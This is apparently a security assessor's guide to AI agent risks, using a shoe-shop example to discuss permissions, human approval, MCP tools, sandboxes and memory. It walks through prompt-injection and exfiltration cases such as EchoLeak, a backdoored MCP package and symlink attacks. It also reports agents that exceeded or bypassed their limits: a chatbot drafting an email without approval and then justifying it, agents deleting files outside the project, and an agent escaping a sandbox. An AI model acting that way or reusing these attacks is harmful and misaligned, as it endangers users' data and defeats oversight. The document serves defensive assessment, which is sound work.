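They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, and some enforced different permissions from those the user had apparently chosen. With the "Needs approval" setting on, Anthropic's Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval, but when questioned, Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. In its ordinary mode, ChatGPT asked for approval before using Gmail. In agent mode, which controls a remote browser, it opened Gmail without asking, and the researchers found no way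 to set permissions for that browser. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to revoke a session's access to a folder.

Codex did better in one respect, because its AI reviewer was off by default and had a visible switch, although the switch covered every tool in the session at once. These products change quickly and the researchers could observe them only from outside, so the individual faults may no longer exist. But an assessor should still test a permission setting rather than rely on its label.

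### Human approval as a control

Many agents ask a person to approve risky actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that this is usually a weak control, though a risk assessment can easily list it as a strong one. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

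The 97% is weak evidence by itself, since most of the commands were probably safe. A controlled study offers better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's alternative, an AI classifier that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

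Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't hurt their own projects, but they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. The figure for a developer at work could be much higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher for approval to count as much of a safeguard.

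An assessor who assumes that approval stops nine in ten dangerous commands expects 10 out of 100 to get through, but at the rate in the study, 86 would. Approval records can also be misleading, because they show that a person agreed even when that person barely read the request. NIST compares this to attacks that flood people with login requests until they accept one, and warns that constant approval requests undermine the accountability they are supposed to provide.

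People seem to pay more attention when the agent asks about something larger. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, although some of those plans were probably poor rather than dangerous. In the shop, Maria might carefully check one request a day to refund more than $100, especially if it shows the customer, the amount and the reason, but she is unlikely to do the same for the sixtieth request to open an order. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with its classifier in place.

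### When one agent delegates to another

Suppose the shop now splits the work between three agents. Agent A handles email, agent B checks returned shoes and agent C pays refunds. Maria asks A to deal with Ms Lee's message, A asks B to process the return, and B asks C to pay.

| Holder | If permissions shrink at each step | If each agent uses its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | Read any order, refund up to $200, email customers | The same |
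| Agent A | Read order 1042, refund up to $90 on it, email Ms Lee | Read any order, refund up to $200, email anyone |
| Agent B | Read order 1042, refund up to $90 on it | Read any order, change stock records |
| Agent C | Refund $90 to Ms Lee's card, once | Refund any order, up to $5,000 |

In the middle column, each agent passes on only the permissions the next job needs. If an agent holds permissions P and the next job needs N, the next agent receives P ∩ N, the permissions in both sets. So no agent can do anything on Maria's behalf that she couldn't do herself, however long the chain gets.

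In the right-hand column, authority can grow as a request moves between agents. A fraudster's email persuades A to request a $900 refund. A passes the request to B, which passes it to C. C's software recognises B as one of the shop's agents and pays from its own account, although Maria couldn't have approved more than $200. Anyone who can influence A may therefore be able to use the combined permissions of all three agents, which is far more than a reader would expect from A's entry in the asset list.

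Permissions can grow in other ways. A might forward its whole token to B because a narrower one takes more work to obtain. B might combine records from two agents into an answer that Maria has no right to see, a problem that Booth and colleagues raise for single agents as well. If several users share an agent's memory, the agent can carry one user's text into another's job. If Maria withdraws her request, C may still hold a valid token.

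Current standards handle a single delegation better than a chain of them. *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, a commentary from the identity-security group NHI Mgmt Group, says that OAuth can represent one party acting for another but doesn't fully cover a chain from A to B to C, where the record of who authorised what can fragment. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as a possible way to carry that record along the chain and narrow the authority at each step. The IETF draft *Architecture for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* (2026) proposes tracing each action back to a responsible human but doesn't define a protocol for doing so.

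Whichever format the shop uses, the payment system should check the token itself rather than rely on C's assurance that Maria approved the refund, because C may be repeating what a stranger wrote. Even a correct token doesn't guarantee that the refund is deserved. If a fraudster convinces A that a pair of shoes is on its way back, the chain will produce a properly limited token for a fraudulent $90 refund.

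The shop has even less control if B belongs to a courier company, because the shop can't set B's permissions and may not see its logs. The initial phase of the NCCoE project doesn't cover outside agents from untrusted sources. For now, the shop could treat messages from the courier's agent much like customers' emails, using them as information about a parcel but giving them no authority to order a refund.

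## What crosses the boundary between an agent, its tools and outside content?

Customers often write to the shoe shop to ask where their parcels are, so the shop connects its email agent to the courier's MCP server. The server offers a tool called "track parcel". When Mr Osei asks about his boots, the exchange goes like this:

1. On connecting, the agent's software fetched the tool's definition from the courier. It contains a name, a description in plain English and a list of accepted parameters, and the model has this text in its context before it reads any email.
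2. The model requests a call to "track parcel" with Mr Osei's tracking number.
3. The harness sends the request to the courier, along with a key that identifies the shop.
4. The server returns the parcel's status, the time of the last scan and a delivery note.
5. The harness adds this result to the context, and the model writes a reply.

The agent sends a tool a command, its parameters and a credential, and receives the tool's definition and a result. The shop could give away data or authority through what the agent sends, and text written by someone else could steer the model if it arrives in a definition or result.

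A delivery note is untrusted content even when it comes from a trusted courier's server, because customers write the notes themselves (for example, "leave it with the neighbour"). Anyone who can place an order can therefore put text in front of the shop's agent.

### What to check on an MCP connection

| Direction | What crosses | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Outward | The command | Whether the tool only reads, or can also change something, such as a delivery address |
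| Outward | The parameters | Whether any of them accepts free text, which could carry customer data away |
| Outward | The credential | Whether the key works only for this server, and what it permits there |
| Inward | The definition | Who wrote it, who approved it and whether it can change afterwards |
| Inward | The result | Who could have written each part of it |

Free text needs the most scrutiny, whether the agent is sending or receiving it. If "track parcel" also accepts an optional comment, a hijacked agent could put a customer's home address there, and the courier would receive it as part of a routine request. If the tool needs only a twelve-digit number, ordinary software can reject anything else before it leaves the shop.

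The same method works on results. A parcel's status can take only a few values, so the harness could pass on the status and the time and drop the delivery note. This would close off one route for prompt injection, but the agent could no longer tell Mr Osei that his boots are next door. Most defences in this area involve a similar trade-off.

The credential matters because the courier's server receives it. If the shop used the same key for the courier and its own order system, a thief who broke into that server could read the shop's orders. If the courier had a separate key, the thief could use it only for parcels.

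An assessor should also be wary of the labels that come with tools. MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only, but that label is a claim by the server's publisher. Under the MCP specification, clients must not trust such labels unless they trust the server.

### Who publishes the server, and can it change?

Some MCP servers run on the provider's computers, as the courier's does. Others are packages that a developer downloads from a public registry and runs locally, where they may also have access to files. In either case the assessor needs to know who publishes the server, because the publisher is not always the company whose name is on it.

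A malicious package can do harm through text that works only if the model follows it, or through code that runs regardless of how the model responds. Truong-Le and colleagues count these as separate attacks even when they arrive together. In their review, attacks on tools, MCP and the action layer made up the largest share of the 284 attacks they identified, although more papers covered prompt injection.

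A package called postmark-mcp is a good example of the code kind. It let an agent send messages through Postmark, a service that companies use to send email, but Postmark hadn't published it. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that the package was stealing mail. The first fifteen versions had worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a hidden copy of every message to an address outside the user's organisation.

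Code first crossed a trust boundary when the developer accepted a package from the registry that a stranger had published under a familiar name. The update crossed the same boundary, but the developer had already approved the package and had little reason to inspect the new code. The last crossing was outward, when the tool passed email to the email service with an extra recipient added.

The model worked correctly. It called the tool to send an email to the right person, and the tool sent it. The tool's description did not have to change, so a check on descriptions alone would have missed the copying. Blocking connections to unfamiliar addresses would not have stopped the copies either, because they left through Postmark's legitimate service.

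Pinning the package to a reviewed version would have helped, at least for those who installed an early version. But the developer then has to review each update before accepting it, which takes time and delays security fixes. It also helps to follow a link from the company's own website instead of searching the registry by name.

The shop never holds a remote server's code, so it can't lock the version. It can store a fingerprint of each tool's definition, a short code computed from the text. If the text changes, so does the fingerprint, and the shop can suspend the tool until somebody approves the new wording. This catches a rewritten description, but the courier could still change what the tool does without changing its description. The shop can only guard against that by limiting what it sends and being careful with what comes back.

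### Can the model keep data and instructions apart?

Language models have no firm line between data and instructions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) goes too far in concluding from this that any untrusted data an agent retrieves is in effect executable code. A processor runs every valid instruction it receives, whereas a model often ignores instructions planted in data, at a rate researchers can measure.

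In January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) described early measurements of agent hijacking in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent receives a legitimate task and encounters a planted instruction while doing it. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the known attacks better than most models of the time.

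The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, practising on some of the jobs and testing on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. These figures compare an existing attack with a tailored one on the same model, so they don't measure the effect of adding a defence.

The model is now obsolete, but two other findings still affect how an assessor should read a test. Across five malicious tasks, CAISI found that attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but both the success rate and the potential harm varied widely by task. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script worked often, and getting it to steal and delete the user's largest files worked less often, but either would be disastrous.

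CAISI also found that trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 tries would almost always succeed, so some tasks must have been much harder to achieve than others. An assessor therefore can't calculate the effect of repeated attacks from a single-attempt rate, and needs a test that repeats them.

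Public competitions give attackers more time and variety. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) analyses one run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. This low rate includes everyone's failed experiments, and at least one attack succeeded against every model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

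More capable models weren't always more robust. Attacks that worked on robust models often worked on less robust ones too, but the reverse was rare. An organization that picks a less robust model is therefore exposed to attacks developed for more robust ones.

### Attack success rates in 2026

Gray Swan also turns the competition's attacks into a benchmark. A recent version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that transferred well between models. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success with one attempt and a 1.0% chance within 15. The chance within 15 attempts was 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. The Claude models were tested without their defences against prompt injection.

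Harder tests gave much less comfortable results, as these figures from the same system card show.

| Setting | Model | Attempts per scenario | Success without injection defences | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Fable 5.1 | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, in 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, in 36 scenarios |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Opus 5 | 200 | 90.93% of attempts, in 40 scenarios | 18.21% of attempts, in 40 scenarios |
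| Operating a computer's screen, 14 scenarios | Fable 5.1 | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios |
| Web browser, 110 scenarios | Fable 5.1 | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, in 10 scenarios | 0% |

The defences in the coding and screen tests are probes that check each tool result for planted instructions before the model acts on it. The browser test adds the classifier discussed earlier, which can block a dangerous action before the agent carries it out.

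The same model scored 1% on one test and 57% on the other because the attackers had very different advantages. The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, while for the coding test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios it later attacked. Anthropic regards the coding test as a stress test, since real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection if they keep trying. That is reasonable up to a point, but anyone can subscribe to a popular agent and practise on it, and in CAISI's 2025 tests, attacks written for one simulated workplace also worked in the other three.

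The browser result looks best, but the test was easier. Anthropic generated the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and reused them without adapting them to Fable 5.1 or to the defences.

In the coding test, the probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 57% to 13%, but the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack fell only from 38 to 36. The probes would stop many opportunists but might only delay an attacker who can try 200 times. The scenario count is the relevant figure if an attacker gets that many attempts, and a shop that accepts unlimited email from strangers can't rule that out.

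When a safety classifier flags a request, Anthropic's software may pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test, it did so about 64% of the time. Every successful attack recorded against "Fable 5.1" came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. An assessor should therefore ask which models might read the untrusted text, because a product may use models other than the one it is named after.

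Scores also go out of date. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark when it came out. In the September card, after the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, it scored 4.8%. Anthropic had also changed how it ran the test, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase. New attacks will continue to appear. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, lists six rounds of the competition since late 2025 and a separate bug bounty against agents already in use.

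Models have become better at resisting attacks, but unevenly. In February, VentureBeat reported that 17.8% of single attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer's screen. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Fable 5.1's rate of 0.07% in a similar setting is a large improvement, though the tests aren't identical. In a coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts, but by September a stronger attacker was succeeding against newer models in almost every coding scenario, so a zero in a system card may only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough.

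Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on all its prompt injection tests. It also reports that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

Companies are difficult to compare because they publish different kinds of results. In June, VentureBeat found that Anthropic tested four settings and reported results for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connectors to outside services, and Google published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3. OpenAI has since added results for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for attacks typed directly into the chat and higher rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content.

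So a good model is a useful control, but an assessor shouldn't rely on it as the boundary. The remaining rate of successful attacks may be tolerable for a small shop that few people try to attack, but it is more worrying for a product with a million users, since an attacker can send the same email to all of them.

### Separating planning from reading

Several designs assume that the model will sometimes obey hostile text, and rely on ordinary software to limit the damage. The evidence for safeguards in general is patchy. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases where a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack, but the safeguard had been tested against that attack in only 278 of them, and strong protection was uncommon.

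In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the agent between two models. The first receives only the user's request and selects which tools to call. The second processes untrusted text but has no tools. Software between them stores whatever the second model extracts, so the first can refer to "the order number from the email" without receiving the email.

In the shop, Maria's request to clear the morning's messages would produce a plan: read each message, extract the order number, classify the message as a refund, an exchange or a question, look up the order and draft a reply. A hostile email might cause a wrong classification, but it couldn't add a step that sends a hundred orders to an outside address, because the plan existed before anyone opened the email.

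The agent becomes less flexible in return. If a customer asks for something the plan doesn't cover, such as splitting an order between two addresses, the agent can't work out the steps after reading the message and has to leave the request to Maria. A coding agent would lose more, since its next step often depends on an error message.

### Tracking where data came from

An attacker can still supply bad values to a fixed plan. If the plan is to send an invoice to the address in an email, whoever wrote the email chooses where the invoice goes.

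To prevent this, the software can attach a label to each value that records its source and keep the label when it copies or combines values. Each tool then has a rule about the labels it accepts. The shop's email tool might accept an address from the customer database and refuse one that came from a message. This is one way to implement the access rules NIST wants, which depend on where input came from.

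*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that combines this tracking with a separate planner. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's legitimate jobs with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, or about one-twelfth fewer. AgentDojo's jobs are fairly short and well defined, so the gap could easily be wider in messier work.

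Labels also tend to spread. Once a model has read a customer's email, anything it writes might reflect that email, so to be safe, the software has to label all of the model's output as untrusted. After a few steps, the rules may block most of what the agent tries to do, and someone then has to relax them or approve exceptions by hand.

### Signing and checking each call

*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, February 2026) proposes checking every request that crosses one of four boundaries in an agent system: prompts, tools, data and context (the state the agent keeps during a conversation). Software outside the model verifies a cryptographic signature, which proves who sent the request and that nobody altered it, and then checks the request against the organisation's policies.

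A policy P consists of the resources it allows (R), those it denies (D) and constraints such as spending limits (C). When two policies apply, the software combines them:

- It allows a resource only if both policies do (R₁ ∩ R₂).
- It denies a resource if either policy does (D₁ ∪ D₂).
- It applies the stricter constraint.

If the shop's general policy allows refunds up to $200 and the support team's policy allows up to $100, the agent can refund at most $100. A third policy could lower that limit but never raise it, so a request can't gain authority as it passes between agents, provided every step applies the earlier policies.

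Policies can also require an attestation, a signed statement that some earlier step took place. The shop could require one from the warehouse scanner before any refund. If a fraudster then tricked the agent into accepting that a pair of shoes was on its way back, the shop would still not pay, because the scanner would have no record of the shoes. This seems the most useful part of the proposal for agents, since it relies on another system's record instead of the model's judgment. However, honest customers would have to wait longer for their money.

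Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system caught every violation in 174 test cases and raised no false alarms, and they describe its guarantees as deterministic. Rajagopalan works for a security company, MACAW Security. Their claim that an attacker would have to break the cryptography is a bigger problem, because if the policy allows a $90 refund without an attestation, an attacker can use an email to persuade the agent to issue that refund through a correctly signed, permitted call. They acknowledge that users have to supply the policies and that a compromised application can still do whatever those policies permit.

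The guarantees also assume that nobody can bypass the checking software or tamper with the services that store the policies. If a policy is missing, the system treats it as imposing no limits, though a cautious designer might have preferred a refusal.

Each check takes less than a millisecond, and connecting an existing agent framework took Rajagopalan and Rao 200 to 500 lines of code. Writing the policies takes more work. A company with 4,096 employees in groups of eight has 585 teams and departments, and each might need its own policy. Rajagopalan and Rao argue that the number of policies grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, because teams inherit from departments, but the logarithm gives the number of levels in the hierarchy, which in this example is four above the individual. The policy language doesn't allow overrides, so an unusual job requires a temporary group with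 time-limited permissions. A small shop could manage this work for refunds but might not do it for much else.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

In 2025, Willison also popularised a simpler rule under the name "the lethal trifecta". A single agent should never combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out, because together they give an attacker everything needed to steal the data. An assessor can apply the rule to a diagram in a few minutes without estimating how often the model will fail.

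EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, had all three. Copilot answers questions using an employee's email, documents and chats. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed that an outsider could use it to steal internal information, along the following path:

1. The outsider sent the employee an email with instructions for Copilot written into it. This took untrusted content into the mailbox, and the employee didn't have to open it.
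2. Later, the employee asked Copilot a work question. Copilot's search judged the email relevant and placed it in the model's context next to internal documents.
3. The model followed the email and wrote some of the private information into a web address in its answer.
4. The employee's software automatically requested that address, as it would to display an image, and so delivered the information to the outsider.

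Microsoft defended two of these boundaries, with a filter for injected instructions and restrictions on outside links, but the attack got past both. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported that it had affected no customers.

The outbound channel is the part an assessor would most easily miss. Displaying an answer was enough to send data out, so Copilot didn't need a tool for sending messages. An assessor who looked only at a list of tools would have concluded that the agent had no outbound channel. The assessor has to ask what every program that handles the output will do with it, including the one that only displays it.

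Removing one of the three elements can make an agent much less useful or barely affect it. Copilot would lose much of its purpose without internal documents or email from outside, but very little if it never loaded images from outside addresses.

The rule also covers only data theft, not other kinds of harm. A fraudulent refund, for example, requires no private data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, from October 2025, partly closes this gap by extending the first element to include sensitive systems as well as private data, and the third to include any action that changes something. Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three elements should work under human supervision, but the approval study showed that such supervision may achieve little.

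The shop's email agent breaks the rule in either version, because it reads strangers' messages, can see customers' orders and sends replies. If it couldn't send replies, Maria would have to send every message herself, and if it couldn't see orders, it would have nothing useful to write. The shop can instead limit what private information is exposed by giving the agent the key that opens only the order under discussion and having ordinary software send the reply only to the address on that order, regardless of the model's output. A hijacked agent could still send a customer something false, but it could reach only that customer's private information.

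## Which files, stored memory and parts of the machine can the agent reach?

Tom maintains the shoe shop's website with a coding agent on his laptop. The agent runs commands under his account, so it can open any file Tom can unless something limits it. "Filesystem access" is too broad an entry for a risk assessment, because those files differ in who wrote them, who else uses them and what happens if they change.

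| Zone | On Tom's laptop | If the agent reads it | If the agent writes to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working folder | The website's code | It may meet text from outside contributors | It can break the site or destroy unsaved work |
| Home directory | Personal documents, the key to the shop's server | It can leak the key | It can delete the documents or let a stranger log in |
| System files | Installed programs | Usually little | It can alter programs that every user runs |
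| Shared drives | Supplier contracts, colleagues' files | It can expose other people's data | Colleagues open the altered files on their own machines |
| Temporary files | Scratch copies, half-finished downloads | It may find other programs' data | Another program may pick up an altered file |
| Configuration files | Editor settings, the agent's own instructions | It may find keys | It can change what a program, or the agent itself, does later |

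Configuration files are scattered through the other zones, and many of them sit in the working folder.

Agents often do damage outside the working folder. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. They studied the impact of the incidents in the 207 reports that confirmed harm or demonstrated an attack. Where they could tell, 42% involved harm outside the project and 40% involved irreversible harm. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory, because the command line treats "~" as shorthand for that directory.

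Most of these cases happened without an attacker. Prompt injection contributed to the incident in 21 of the 290 reports, while in 130 the model took a wrong action. The reports can't be used to estimate how often agents misuse files, because people post about dramatic losses and may never notice a leak.

### Writing can amount to executing

Operating systems usually distinguish the rights to read a file, to write to it (change its contents) and to execute it (run it as a program). Withholding the execute right is a weak safeguard on its own, because an interpreter such as Python can run a script that it only has permission to read. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes Codex permission profiles that leave out the execute right and give each path "read", "write" or "deny".

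The write right is more powerful than it looks, as in this example:

1. Tom's agent reads a bug report that contains planted instructions.
2. The agent follows them and saves a settings file in the working folder, where it has permission to write.
3. Tom ends the session.
4. The next morning he opens the folder in his code editor. The editor finds the settings file and runs the command in it, with all of Tom's permissions.

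*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) tested eight attacks against two setups modelled on those in real coding agents. One had a list of allowed tools, and the other also ran commands in an operating-system sandbox. All eight attacks succeeded against both setups. The sandbox worked throughout, but it covered only the agent's commands, and the editor ran outside it.

A model can also later read the files an agent edits. Coding agents load standing instructions from files, so an agent that can edit those files can write part of its own next prompt.

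Codex and Claude Code both make some of these files read-only, even inside the working folder. Such lists cover only the cases that somebody has thought of. They also can't include every file that Tom will later run, because he wants the agent to edit tests and build scripts, so he has to review those changes before running them. For each place the agent can write, an assessor should therefore record which programs, people or agents will later run or obey what they find there.

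### Why checks on path names fail

A rule might allow the agent to write only in the website's folder, and the harness might enforce it by checking the path in each request. But a path that starts in that folder can lead to a file outside it. A relative path can include a step up to the parent folder. The folder can also contain a link, which is an entry that redirects to another file, such as Tom's server key. Even if the harness works out the true destination, another program can swap in a link after the check and before the harness opens the file.

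*GhostApproval*, a disclosure by the security company Wiz, describes how a malicious project could use links to lead six coding assistants, including Claude Code and Cursor, to files outside the working folder. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, several of them resolved the links to their real destination but showed the developer only the harmless file name. Even a careful developer would have seen nothing suspicious, whereas the testers in Anthropic's approval study could have caught the dangerous command by reading it. Amazon, Google and Cursor shipped fixes.

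Commey found a related flaw in a system designed to prevent this kind of attack. A reviewer approved a request to read a test certificate through a link. A script then pointed the link at a file of passwords, and the approval still worked. The fix tied each approval to the file itself as well as to the request.

Command filters have a similar weakness because they check a command's text rather than its effect. Codex had about 120 filter rules when Zhong and colleagues examined it, but a rule that blocks the usual delete command won't stop a short Python script from deleting the same file. Filters that misclassified a command's effect contributed to 52 of the 290 reports. Agents could also use shell commands to get around restrictions that the harness placed only on its own file tools, a common failure that contributed to 77 reports.

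### Enforcement in the operating system

The operating system is a better place to enforce these limits because every program has to go through it to open a file or network connection, however the command is written. It can also apply the same limits to any programs the command starts.

OpenAI's first sandbox for Codex on Windows blocked the network mainly by changing settings that programs consult before they connect. This stopped many ordinary tools, but Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, calls it "only advisory" because a program could ignore the settings and connect directly. The current version runs commands under a separate Windows user account, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from that account. Unlike the first version, it requires administrator rights to set up.

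An operating-system rule can still fail if it identifies files by name. The macOS sandbox follows ordinary links to their destination, but a file can also have a second, equally valid name, called a hard link. A rule about the first name doesn't cover the second. Commey's system works out which file a request will reach, decides whether to allow it, and checks that it has the same file when it opens it.

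Commey ran 74 attacks against this system and the two simpler setups. Of these, 66 succeeded against the tool list, 56 against the tool list with a command sandbox, and 2 against Commey's system, which held 14 for a person to review. The figure of 56 makes command sandboxes look worse than they are, because 21 of those attacks targeted approvals or the signing of requests, or came from the agent's own process, none of which a command sandbox is meant to control.

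A fairer comparison uses the ten attacks in the set that reproduce publicly disclosed incidents. The tool list alone stopped none of them, the tool list and sandbox together stopped four, and Commey's system blocked seven and held the other three for review. Commey designed both the system and the tests, so other attackers would probably do better against it. The system also completed only four of seven ordinary programming workflows, while the simpler setups completed all seven. For instance, it blocks programs from starting other programs, which many build tools need to do.

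### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Isolation can surround a single command, the whole agent or an entire operating system.

| Approach | What it isolates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Application-level rules | Nothing by themselves, since the harness or a library only checks requests | Whatever a permitted command does once it runs |
| Operating-system sandbox around commands | Shell commands and the programs they start | The agent's own file tools and local MCP servers |
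| Operating-system sandbox around the whole agent | File tools and local MCP servers as well | Permitted folders and sites, and flaws in the shared kernel |
| Container | A separate set of files and programs | Folders and keys shared with it, the network unless a firewall blocks it, and the shared kernel |
| Virtual machine | A complete operating system with its own kernel | Folders and keys shared with it, and any network access |

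Programs in a container use the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel may let them escape. *SandboxEscapeBench*, a test described in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), deliberately includes known container weaknesses, and capable models could find and exploit them. An assessor should therefore check a container's configuration before relying on it much.

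Application-level rules are useful for decisions that an operating system can't make, such as whether a refund is too large. But somebody has to set them up. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* acknowledges that the toolkit allows every action if nobody loads a policy, so a team could install it and list it as a control without getting any protection from it.

A virtual machine provides the strongest separation, but it is awkward for someone like Tom. Wiesen rejected the one built into Windows because Codex has to work with the developer's actual files and tools, and because Windows Home doesn't include it.

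Isolation can't protect the working folder if the agent has to change it. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the damage looked like part of the job, but the user could still reject it. The filesystem can't undo a leak once an agent has read a secret, so it prompts the user before an agent opens sensitive files.

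### The network

*Tracekit Box* (2026) observes that a coding agent needs the network, credentials and a way to return its work, and can do harm through any of them. A virtual machine that contains Tom's server key and has open internet access can leak the key as easily as his laptop can.

Allowing only approved sites reduces the risk. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company does this for its own staff, with approval required for unfamiliar domains. But an approved site can still receive stolen data. Anyone can open an account on GitHub, for example, so approving the whole site also approves an attacker's account there. Both attacks that beat Commey's system sent a disguised secret to an approved address. A filter may also miss a route, as happened when an OpenAI research agent got out of a training sandbox.

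Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* notes that isolating an agent doesn't change what it sends to the model, so the provider still receives the files the agent reads.

### The defaults in two coding agents

Anthropic's 2026 documentation for Claude Code and OpenAI's 2026 documentation for Codex, *Agent approvals & security*, give the following defaults for work on the user's own computer.

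| Setting | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | Off until someone turns it on | On |
| Where commands can write | The working folder and a temporary folder for that user | The working folder and temporary folders, including the system's shared one |
| What commands can read | Almost the whole computer | Almost the whole computer |
| Network for commands | No sites approved at first | Off |
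| Read-only inside the working folder | Agent and editor settings, startup files, parts of the version history | Agent settings, the version history |

The Claude Code column describes the sandbox when it is turned on. Without it, Claude Code relies on its permission rules and on the classifier that reviews actions. Even with the sandbox on, Claude Code's file tools and local MCP servers run outside it. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Anthropic suggests checking that the sandbox is running by having the agent try to create a file outside the permitted folders.

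Neither default stops commands from reading Tom's server key. While Codex's network access is off, a command that reads the key can't send it anywhere. But Tom might turn it on months later to install a package, without thinking about the key. Anthropic warns that file and network limits depend on each other, because an agent with network access can leak files, and an agent that can write anywhere can alter the system to gain network access.

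Keeping the key away from the agent is safer. In the cloud version of Codex, secrets are available only during environment setup, and OpenAI's software removes them before the agent starts. Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead of the real key, and software outside the sandbox substitutes the key only in requests to approved sites. A hijacked agent could still use the key at those sites during the session but couldn't copy it.

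### Memory as a boundary

An assessor should treat an agent's memory as a data store with its own trust boundary. Suppose a fraudster emails the shop that "customers with VIP orders never need to return their shoes", and the email agent saves this as a note. Three weeks later, while answering a different customer, the agent retrieves the note and issues a refund. By then the note looks like something the agent learned from its own work, and the fraudster's email is no longer in the agent's context.

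Truong-Le and colleagues found that 31 of the 34 memory and retrieval attacks they reviewed take effect only when the agent recalls the planted text. A test that ends with the first conversation would miss nearly all of them.

Coding agents often have several levels of memory, such as one for a single project and one for all of a user's projects. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini CLI could write to the user-wide memory through a built-in tool, even with its sandbox on. An instruction planted in one project could therefore reach the agent in all of that user's other projects. In several agents, including Claude Code, a memory file can import other files, so anyone who can edit an imported file can also write to memory.

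For the shop's email agent, an assessor might record the following.

| Store | Who can write to it | Who reads it | How to erase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The shop's owner, and the agent if it can edit the file | The model, in every session | Restore an earlier version |
| The agent's notes | The agent, and indirectly anyone who emails the shop | The model, whenever a note seems relevant | Delete every note that came from the hostile message |
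| Saved conversations | Maria, customers and the tools that returned results | The model, if Maria resumes one | Delete the conversation and any notes made from it |

Those who write to memory indirectly, through the agent, matter most, and they won't appear in permission records because only the agent has an account on the memory store. The list of readers should show whether notes about one customer can appear in another's conversation. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises separate environments for users who must not share data, and the same rule makes sense for memory.

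If the agent summarised the fraudster's email and later combined the summary with other notes, deleting the email leaves the summary and the combined notes in place. The shop can find and remove them only if each note carries a record of its source. Few safeguards help with this. Of the 452 that Truong-Le and colleagues identified for attacks of all kinds, 14 repair damaged state and 2 support recovery after an incident. An assessor can at least plant a harmless note, look for it in another user's session, delete it and look again.

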